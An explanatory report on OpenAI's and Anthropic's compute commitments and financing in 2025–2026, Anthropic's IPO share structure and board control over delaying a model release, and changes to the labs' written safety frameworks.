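On January 21, 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX announced Stargate, a venture that intended to invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years. That was 50 times what Sutskever had thought the hardware for AGI would cost in total. The announcement did not oblige anyone to spend the money, but over the next 22 months OpenAI and Anthropic signed contracts for even larger sums, much of which they will have to pay even if their revenue forecasts are wrong.

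### OpenAI's changing total

In November 2025 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 the company told investors that it was aiming to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July the company put the total for 2026 through 2030 at about $856 billion in a private presentation for a computing deal.

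| Date | Stated total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 (Stargate) | $500 billion | 4 years | $125 billion |
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | 8 years | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | $600 billion | 5 years, if counted from 2026 | $120 billion |
| July 2026 | $856 billion | 5 years | $171 billion |

About two-thirds of the drop in the February figure came from the shorter period, so the cut was less drastic than it looked. By July, OpenAI planned to spend almost as much per year as Altman had described in November. The totals may not cover the same things, though. Stargate's $500 billion was for the partners to invest in construction, and Stan notes that OpenAI described the February figure as compute and the July figure as computing power and infrastructure.

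### Contracts, options and announcements

Altman's $1.4 trillion figure combined purchase contracts, options, letters of intent and term sheets. A purchase contract obliges the buyer to pay, while an option lets a company buy without obliging it to. A letter of intent or term sheet records what two companies plan to do and usually leaves both free to change their minds.

| Supplier | What OpenAI agreed | Type of agreement |
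|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion of cloud computing | Signed contract |
| Microsoft | $250 billion of cloud computing | Signed contract |
| Amazon | About $138 billion of cloud computing | Signed contracts |
| CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4 billion of computing | Signed contracts that OpenAI can partly cancel |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts of chips, bought in stages | Purchase agreement, with an option on AMD's shares |
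| Nvidia | 10 gigawatts of chips, with up to $100 billion of investment from Nvidia | Letter of intent |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of custom chips | Term sheet |

The dollar figures for the signed contracts come from AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), except Amazon's, which is its $248 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic combined minus Anthropic's $110 billion. They add up to the full $730.4 billion that the outlet's tracker lists for OpenAI, so the tracker apparently includes nothing for AMD, Nvidia or Broadcom. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the 26 gigawatts in those three deals would cost about $1 trillion. Some of those chips would probably go into data centers that the cloud contracts already pay for, so adding the two sums would count some of the money twice.

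Even for the signed contracts, outsiders do not know how firmly OpenAI is bound. The company has no public filings of its own, and its suppliers' published documents do not show whether it can cancel its contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, which total $688 billion.

In 2026 Nvidia twice cut its planned financial support for OpenAI by more than half before committing to it. Early in the year it replaced a planned investment of up to $100 billion with a $30 billion equity stake (Tech Times, *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B*, 2026). Nvidia had also proposed to guarantee up to $250 billion of the financing for an OpenAI data center in Ohio, but in August it cut its initial commitment to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, 2026). The smaller guarantee covers a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts on a planned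 8-gigawatt campus (Lilly, *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, 2026).

### OpenAI's accounts and private fundraising

OpenAI's signed contracts are worth about 56 times its 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion. Its costs that year were about $34 billion, including roughly $19 billion for research and development and almost $6 billion for sales and marketing, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Revenue was about 30 percent above the company's internal target of $10 billion.

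Almost half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' summary of the audited results that Zitron reported. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft, its supplier and part owner, more than it took in from all its customers. Microsoft and SoftBank, another part owner, together supplied about 9 percent of OpenAI's revenue.

In the July presentation, OpenAI forecast revenue of about $36 billion for 2026 and $350 billion for 2030, which would require growth of about 77 percent a year for four years. Its annualized revenue grew at that rate in the year to the end of September 2026, reaching $50 billion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). The forecast thus assumes that OpenAI can maintain its current growth rate until its revenue is almost ten times as large. Few companies have done that, though OpenAI and Anthropic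 have both grown faster in the past.

OpenAI also expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it took in from 2026 through 2030. That was $27 billion less than it had forecast in May, even though its compute total had risen since February. Stan explains that OpenAI's partners are paying for much of the construction, which keeps the cost out of its cash figures for now.

The forecast is very sensitive to revenue growth. If annual revenue rises smoothly from $36 billion to $350 billion, OpenAI will take in about $760 billion over the five years. If revenue grows by 50 percent a year instead, which would still be very fast, the total will be about $475 billion. The $285 billion shortfall would roughly double the cash OpenAI has to raise, unless it can cut spending.

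Investors have so far supplied the money. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, the largest private funding round on record. The investors included Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, which all sell computing to OpenAI, as well as SoftBank and about two dozen others. The round covers less than half of the projected $278 billion.

On June 8 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted an S-1. It said a listing might be a while away because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company", according to Associated Press' *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). In November Brockman said the company would be ready to go public in 2027. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also seeking around $30 billion at a valuation that could exceed $1.4 trillion. On November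 6, investors sent it $11 billion, with up to $9 billion more possible, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, almost 50 percent higher than in March.

### Anthropic's $900.9 billion

Anthropic's obligations are easier to check because it has published an S-1. The $900.9 billion total, mostly for computing, comes from the amended version of November 10, 2026. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Almost all of the remaining $449 billion falls between 2031 and 2045.

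Reports in October gave much lower totals. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Anthropic had left the yearly table of obligations blank in its first public filing. Reporters therefore had to add up deals that the company described separately, and they made different choices about what to include.

| Source | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn, October 26 | At least $475 billion | Cloud purchases only |
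| Forlini, October 26 | $542 billion to $567 billion | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 or 2027, plus capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
| Kahn, October 26 | Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases and chip leases |
| Anthropic, November 2 | $895.4 billion | Commitments of every kind |
| Anthropic, November 10 | $900.9 billion | The same, updated |

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) and Kahn's article appeared in the same magazine on the same day. The $750 billion in *AI* (Parekh, 2026) includes up to $150 billion that Anthropic was still negotiating. The November totals are higher mainly because they also include contracts signed after September 30 and an estimated $451.2 billion of future payments on leases that had not yet begun. Payments on such leases stood at $321.4 billion at the end of June, so they had grown by about $130 billion in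 three months.

The three largest cloud companies have the firmest claims on Anthropic's spending. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum amounts that Anthropic has promised them.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
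| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

If Anthropic uses less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can leave any of the three contracts if that supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it, and it can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. It cannot leave a contract just because its revenue is lower than expected. Google is also due to supply $125 billion to $150 billion of its own AI chips, called TPUs, from 2028 to 2031. Sean reports that Anthropic left this deal out of the obligations table, so it may be in addition to the $900.9 billion.

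Other commitments are much less firm. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in the November 2 filing came with termination rights or depended on conditions, such as the supplier finding financing or getting a permit. One $34.9 billion commitment, to the cloud company Lambda, ends if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its building. Almost none of the $213.8 billion is due before October 2027, so Anthropic would save little in the coming year if these commitments ended.

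Anthropic has also tried to make its commitments in stages. Under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, partners secure buildings and power for data centers dedicated to the company, which then leases the chips. Because power and buildings take longest to arrange, Anthropic reserves the buildings early and orders chips later, when it has a better idea of how many it needs. This postpones part of the cost without delaying the data centers. Anthropic has still already agreed to $125.2 billion in rent under the plan, over five-year leases.

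### Customers who can leave

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for these commitments. It also wrote, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time". Growth can slow and still be fast, but the company has limited margin if revenue falls short of expectations.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than it has, and many can leave at short notice. Businesses that pay by usage supplied about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet earned. Its own obligations in November were more than 80 times as large. Kahn reports that the company is trying to narrow the gap by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums.

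Anthropic may also have to turn away some revenue. It estimates that customers who violated its usage policy accounted for 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion.

### The SpaceX lease

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing from SpaceX, whose AI business competes with it, in the Colossus data centers that Musk's xAI had built to train its own Grok models. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion in all. That total was not guaranteed, because after three months either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term.

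By October, Anthropic and SpaceX had expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion. Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity in December. Two agreements cover the capacity, with initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Neither company can give notice under an agreement until its initial period ends, after which the 90-day notice period applies again.

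Cape Fear Advisors estimates that if Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would be free of both agreements by the end of May 2027. From December until then, it would pay at most about $19 billion, or 15 percent of the headline total. The termination right is therefore valuable if demand falls. But SpaceX has the same right. If demand is strong, when Anthropic would need the capacity most, SpaceX could take it back for its own models or rent it to another laboratory. SpaceX told regulators in June that the computers "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage.

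SpaceX also depends on the deal. One unnamed customer accounted for 34.5 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $5 billion, and Bloomberg reported that this customer was Anthropic. If so, Anthropic's payments equaled about two-thirds of the revenue of SpaceX's AI business. In that case, SpaceX's shareholders, who had accepted Musk's forecast for AI, were also relying heavily on Anthropic's forecast.

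### When suppliers finance their customers

Chip and cloud companies want laboratories to buy more than the laboratories can pay for up front, so the companies often help finance the purchases. They may buy shares in the customer, lend to it, or promise to repay its lenders if it defaults. This is called vendor or supplier financing.

Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends it all on the company's chips. The chip company gets its cash back as revenue and keeps its shares in the laboratory, so it has given up only what the chips cost to make. If the laboratory then earns enough from its own customers to buy more chips, both benefit. If the laboratory fails, the chip company loses the value of its shares and its future sales to the laboratory at the same time. The chip company's reported revenue also overstates demand, because nobody outside the arrangement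 has paid for anything yet.

In October 2025, AMD offered OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages that depend partly on how many chips OpenAI deploys. Besides its $8 billion investment in Anthropic, Amazon has an option to invest up to $5 billion more and has set up a credit facility that becomes available as it delivers computing capacity. Forlini estimates that Anthropic's infrastructure partners could provide financing of $42 billion (Broadcom), $20 billion (Google) and $15 billion (Amazon) in 2026.

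A loss on the $34.5 billion chip deal could fall on Broadcom as well as the lenders, because Broadcom has guaranteed part of the debt. The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as the machines arrive. Senior lenders supply $30 billion, are repaid first and are covered by Broadcom's guarantee, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. Junior lenders supply the other $4.5 billion, are repaid last and have no guarantee. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the machines sold. The table assumes the machines are sold after lenders have paid out the full amount and before Anthropic has repaid any of it.

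| The machines sell for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $1.5 billion |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion |
| $10 billion | $20 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion |
| Nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

The buildings have a similar arrangement. Lenders provided about $15.2 billion for five data centers that the cloud company Fluidstack will rent and supply to Anthropic, and Google has agreed to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. The interest rate on the debt for one site, Lake Mariner in New York, is 7.75 percent even with Google's support. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that lenders still see meaningful risks, possibly including construction delays and the limits of Google's guarantee.

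Lenders accept these arrangements because they move risk to companies that can bear it better. The arrangements work well if one laboratory loses customers to another, since the laboratory gaining customers will want the other's machines. If demand for AI fell everywhere, they would work much less well, because used chips would be cheap and Broadcom would have to pay its guarantee while its own sales were falling. Pension funds and insurers that had lent against several data centers might find that all their loans depended on the same forecast.

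### Ordering too much or too little

At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said that a laboratory that orders too little computing loses customers to competitors, while one that orders too much may not earn enough to pay for it. He said Anthropic planned around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expected to beat about nine times out of ten.

A laboratory that expects $100 billion of demand might commit to $58 billion of computing to meet it, about the same ratio as Anthropic's computing costs to its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It would then be unable to serve more than $100 billion of demand, and would owe the $58 billion even if demand were lower.

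| Actual demand | Revenue | Left after computing costs | Left if it had ordered exactly enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $50 billion | A loss of $8 billion | $21 billion |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | $42 billion | $42 billion |
| $150 billion | $100 billion | $42 billion | $63 billion |

Ordering too much computing costs this laboratory $29 billion, and ordering too little costs it $21 billion. The amounts are similar, but a company can survive smaller profits for much longer than losses. However, the table leaves out the customers who never come back and the research that falls behind for lack of chips when it orders too little.

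Anthropic seems to have ordered too little computing for 2026. In the third quarter it bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing, at significantly higher prices than in its long-term contracts. Its revenue rose by 47 percent from the previous quarter to $16.96 billion, but its spending on compute and infrastructure rose by 77 percent to $9.86 billion. The company attributed its $567 million operating loss mainly to the short-term computing and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. The mistake was expensive but did not endanger the company, which had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments.

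Ordering too much computing would take longer to harm Anthropic. If its revenue stayed at the third quarter's level, it would take in about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion it owes for the first year. After that, its obligations through 2030 average about $117 billion a year. Judging by its adjusted operating margin, it also spends about $18 billion a year on everything else. At those rates, its savings would run out in the spring of 2029 if it canceled nothing and raised no new money. Anthropic would therefore have more than two years to cut costs, cancel what it could and renegotiate the rest. To pay $117 billion a year while keeping computing costs at the same share of revenue as in the third quarter, it would need about $200 billion in annual revenue, about three times what it earns now.

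The laboratories' recent forecasts have been more accurate than those of outsiders. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion by July. AI experts were also too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

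Todd's test is good evidence that the labs were not inventing demand to raise money. But it covered a year and a half of exceptional growth, and half of Anthropic's obligations fall after 2030. Small overestimates also matter more as contracts grow. A 10 percent overestimate of revenue would be $1.3 billion on OpenAI's 2025 sales and $35 billion on its forecast for 2030.

Stock market investors became more skeptical in the fall of 2026. AI shares fell in early October after a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was much lower than people had believed. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 percent, leaving it about 12 percent below its October record, The Next Web reported. Reuters attributed the drop to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. Over October and November, an index of chip companies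 lost a quarter of its value, according to 24/7 Wall St.

Investors sent OpenAI its $11 billion the day after share prices fell, and the fall doesn't show that the revenue forecasts were wrong. The more immediate danger is to smaller cloud companies that have to borrow before they can build. Musk, who sells computing and benefits if they fail, wrote in October that lenders had almost entirely stopped financing companies that depended on AI data centers. Anthropic added a warning to its prospectus that suppliers who couldn't get financing might deliver late, charge more or fail to deliver. If they failed to deliver, Anthropic would lose computing it had planned to use, though some of its conditional obligations would also end.

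## Anthropic's stock market listing and the division of control, 2026

Anthropic's founders designed the company to resist pressure from investors, but in November 2026 it sold $93.5 billion of its shares to the public, about 6 percent of the company. The buyers got a claim on future profits but almost no control, and the founders had more voting power after the sale than before.

### Why Anthropic sold shares

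*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic intends to spend the proceeds of the listing on general corporate purposes, including compute and infrastructure. It already held $131.9 billion, almost twice what it owed for the coming year, so it did not need the proceeds to pay those bills. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had spent very little of the roughly $141 billion it had raised in its history.

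Anthropic's larger bills come later. It expects obligations of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and its savings and the new money together would cover about 55 percent of that. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or further share sales.

Anthropic set the price at $83 a share on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that this was above the proposed range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. AI shares had fallen sharply less than two weeks earlier, but investors' doubts about AI spending evidently did not extend to this offering. The shares began trading on November 19 and closed at $88.91 on November 20.

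Existing shareholders sold about $2 billion of the stock and kept that money. Anthropic (2026) reported in its closing announcement that it also sold $26 billion of non-voting shares privately, at the same price, to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after fees, almost twice the $65 billion it had raised from private investors in May.

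Two of the suppliers, Google and AMD, paid early some of the money they had already conditionally offered. Google paid about $10 billion, which reduced its remaining conditional offer from $20 billion to $10 billion. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as its chips reached delivery and deployment milestones, and the $2.5 billion it paid in November counts toward that total. Excluding these two purchases, the new funding comes to about $105 billion.

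### Five classes of share

Anthropic sold **Class A** shares to the public. Each share has one vote, but all Class A shares together have only 49.9 percent of the general vote, however many Anthropic issues. The company warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any ..." put to shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price.

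**Class N** shares have the same claim on profits but no vote unless the law requires one. Amazon holds 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, before counting the extra shares the underwriters bought. Anthropic has put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund.

**Class T** is a single share that belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It has no financial value and no expiry date, and the trustees use it to elect and remove four of the seven directors. The trustees still choose their own successors, after notifying the board's nominating committee. Neil Buddy Shah chairs the trust. The other trustees are the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The fifth position was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

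The trustees' control over one of the four directors is limited. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, one of the four is a "designated" director. If the trustees nominate someone for that seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of employees.

**Class F** is also a single share, held by the Founder LLC, a limited liability company whose members are the seven founders. It carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, which elects the three directors the trust does not choose. Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. A majority of the founders still in the LLC decides how to vote, which means four people when all seven belong and two when only three are left. If they cannot agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears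 once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

**Class E** goes to employees other than the founders. It has no financial value and carries votes only on limited matters, apparently including the designated director.

The listing changed who elects one of the three directors outside the trust's control. Before it, ordinary shareholders elected two of them and investors with voting preferred shares elected the third, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The founders can now decide all three seats. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, and that the extra votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders.

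The table combines these terms with the default rules of Delaware law, under which Anthropic is incorporated.

| Who | Elect | Remove | Overrule | Amend the charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustees (Class T) | Four directors, one subject to challenge | The same four, with the same exception | No direct power over management | Can block changes that weaken Class T |
| Founders (Class F) | Three directors | The same three | Can outvote all Class A shares on general matters | Can approve or block a change that the board has proposed |
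| Public (Class A) | Three directors, if the founders deadlock | The same three, if the founders deadlock | Nothing while the founders agree | Can decide the general vote only if the founders deadlock |
| Suppliers (Class N) | None | None | Nothing by vote | Can block changes that harm their class |
| Employees (Class E) | The designated director, if the committee refers the choice | Can decide a disputed removal of that director | The trustees, on that seat | Votes on limited matters |
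| Board | Its nominating committee can challenge one trust nominee | The same committee can challenge one removal | Management, on any decision | Must approve a change before shareholders vote |

### If the trust's directors wanted to delay a model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a major new model, and the trust's four directors want to hold it back for three months of extra safety tests. Dario Amodei and the other founders want to release it now.

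The decision first has to reach the directors. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, said he had not seen any explicit requirement that such decisions go to the board. Delaware law gives a board authority over all of a company's business, so the directors could take up the question themselves, but they would need to learn of the danger in time. Anthropic's charter before the listing required the company to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but this may not have covered an ordinary release.

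KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes Anthropic's safety and risk committee as having two directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both chosen by the trust. The paper doesn't mention any power for the committee to halt a release, a power that OpenAI's safety committee has in writing.

If the trust's four directors all vote for the delay, it passes by four votes to three. In late October only three of them were on the board, because Jay Kreps had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. The board would have split three to three, and Amodei could have released the model because the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. The trustees also cannot tell their directors how to vote, because the S-1 denies them authority over strategy and daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

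If all four seats are filled and the board approves the delay, the founders cannot overturn it on their own. They cannot remove the trust's directors for how they voted, because under Delaware law only the class of shares that elected a director can remove that director without cause. They could pass a shareholder resolution in favor of release, but it would normally be only advisory. They could not amend the charter either, because the board must first propose any change, and a change that weakened Class T would also need the trust's consent.

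With the employees' support, the founders could eventually win a board majority. The trustees are free to choose three directors and the founders control three, so the designated director decides which group has a majority. At the next election for that seat, the nominating committee could refuse the trustees' candidate and leave the choice to employees. This is probably what Mowshowitz means when writing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the designated director sided with the founders, they would have a majority without waiting for an election, and the committee could stop the trustees from simply replacing that person.

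Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee's members to be independent of management, but it exempts a company whose board one shareholder controls. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's formal power over the board, so a founder can help block one of the trustees' choices.

Employees might back the delay, since Anthropic has recruited many people who care about safety. But they also own shares whose price could fall, so they might oppose it. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that employees can influence a company faster by threatening to leave than through a vote.

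If the founders support the delay and only outside shareholders object, the shareholders have little recourse. Even if they all vote together, they lose every general vote by 50.1% to 49.9%. If the founders deadlock, outside shareholders could win up to three seats, which is still not a majority. They can also sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money by issuing new ones.

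Suppliers have contracts with Anthropic as well as shares in it. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Anthropic could therefore lose funding if a delay made it miss a target, although only $10 billion of Google's conditional financing was left after November. Zinner cautions that such rights are not evidence that a supplier has used them to apply pressure.

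### Mission, risk and the founders' pledges

Anthropic says on the first page of its S-1 that its directors must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people the company affects and its public purpose, but it does not rank the three. This is a weaker commitment than OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. Anthropic's standard would allow its board to accept a large loss for the sake of safety or to decide that the loss was too large.

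Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the filing. Mowshowitz finds the warning brief, and thinks the company plays down both the danger and how much it is willing to give up for safety. As he reads the filing, Anthropic would let evaluators work inside the company but would slow its frontier development only if the whole industry did. He also thinks its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to rivals if this fails. A prospectus is a poor guide to how a company would behave in a crisis, because its lawyers write it to sell shares and avoid lawsuits. But investors relied on these statements, and some would be surprised if the board later stopped development on its own for safety reasons.

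Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic shares, worth about $16 billion per founder and $112 billion in total at the offer price. The pledge reduces what the founders personally gain from a fast release, though each would still keep about $4 billion of stock. They also keep their control, because the Class F vote does not depend on how many other shares they own. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities.

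### Who can enforce the public benefit duty

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Under Delaware's General Corporation Law, directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to members of the public who would benefit from its purpose, so a person harmed by a model could not sue for breach of the balancing duty. The attorney general has no special role either, unlike at OpenAI, whose controlling shareholder is a charity under state supervision.

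Going public made such a suit much easier to bring. At a private company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares, which at Anthropic's May valuation would have been worth about $19 billion. At a listed company, they need only $2 million worth, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. A safety group with a rich donor could now buy enough shares to sue. The trust almost certainly could not sue, since its one share has no financial value, but it can replace directors.

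The suit would be hard to win. Delaware courts accept a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something no person of sound judgment would approve. Owning company stock does not by itself count as a conflict. The same standard protects directors who delay a model when investors want faster growth and directors who release one after considering serious warnings.

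Compliance with the duty is also hard to measure. Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years. The directors choose the standards, and they need no outside audit unless the company's own rules require one. There is no agreed way to measure "responsible development", so a board could describe almost any release schedule as responsible.

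### Criticisms and Anthropic's answers

Some critics object that Anthropic's promises can change. By default, a Delaware company can give up its public benefit status if the board and a majority of the votes agree, and Anthropic can rewrite its voluntary safety policy without asking shareholders. Stokel-Walker reports that changes to the control structure need substantial agreement from several parties. But as of early October, Anthropic still had not published the trust agreement or a separate voting agreement that might limit how the trustees choose directors. loops infers that the trust agreement must contain any provision for dissolving the trust. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, calls the trust opaque.

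Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters on the structure, but it partly explained its reasons in its filing, saying it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone not bound by the mission acquired the Class T share, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. This is a real safeguard, but courts and shareholders would have to enforce it.

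Popular AI objects that the structure concentrates authority in a small group. Founder control is common in the industry, and 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. The concern is greater at a company that warns its product could endanger humanity. Anthropic's answer in the filing is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, 2026). This answer relies on investors and the public trusting seven people, and it includes no test for whether they still deserve that trust.

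Anthropic presents the trust as an independent check. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) stressed that trustees are independent of management and investors and own no shares. Frazier calls reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and notes that the founders helped select the first ones. Mowshowitz regards the trust as a good governance body but not a safety body. None of the four trustees is known mainly for research on AI safety, which supports his view. The only founding trustee who was, Paul Christiano, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026.

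### Protection from shareholders and from founders

The structure shields safety decisions well from shareholder votes. Under current rules, outside investors cannot elect a majority of the board, and the largest of them have no general vote. But Anthropic still needs their money. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put increasing pressure on the governance structure. The most likely source of that pressure is the next share sale or loan.

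Protection against the founders is weaker. It depends on the trustees promptly filling the board seats they control, four directors staying united, and employees supporting the trust in a dispute over the designated seat. In 2026, the trustees left one of their board seats empty for at least five months while the company prepared for the largest decision in its history.

If enough founders leave, the Class F share will disappear and Class A holders will control the general vote. The board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which will slow any attempt to replace the directors whom shareholders elect. The trust will still choose most of the board. While the Class F share exists, nobody else at Anthropic has the votes to stop the founders and the trust's directors if they agree to release a dangerous model.

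## How safety commitments were rewritten, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI loosened its safety rules in April 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally, which left its directors with a weaker written promise on delaying models than the one the company made in 2023. Both companies cited competitors as a reason. But later in 2026, both held back work on new models at some disadvantage to themselves.

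### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide when a model is too dangerous to release or keep developing. It introduced the framework in December 2023 and issued a second version in April 2025. The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

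OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model counts as High if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping someone with basic training to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases such a model. A model counts as Critical if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified them.

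The new version also changed which dangers OpenAI tracks:

| Danger | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked |
| AI that speeds up its own improvement | Tracked as part of "model autonomy" | Tracked separately |
| AI that acts alone for long periods or copies itself | Tracked as part of "model autonomy" | Under research |
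| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Under research |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework |

OpenAI sets thresholds for the tracked dangers and tests new models against them. For the dangers under research, it is still working out what to measure. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that tests of models' ability to spread disinformation had gone from mandatory to voluntary. OpenAI argued in the framework that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that its usage rules already banned political manipulation.

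Critics also objected to a new provision on rivals. OpenAI announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions:

- OpenAI has to confirm rigorously that the rival has done this.
- It has to judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It has to acknowledge the change publicly.
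- It has to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

Public acknowledgment is the most useful of these conditions, because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had lowered its standard. The last condition would still allow a large drop in protection. If protection could be scored out of 100, and OpenAI scored 80 and a careless rival 20, OpenAI could fall to 21 and still meet that condition. The second condition might prevent such a drop, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met it, and the extra risk from one more weakly protected model can look small once a rival has made the world more dangerous.

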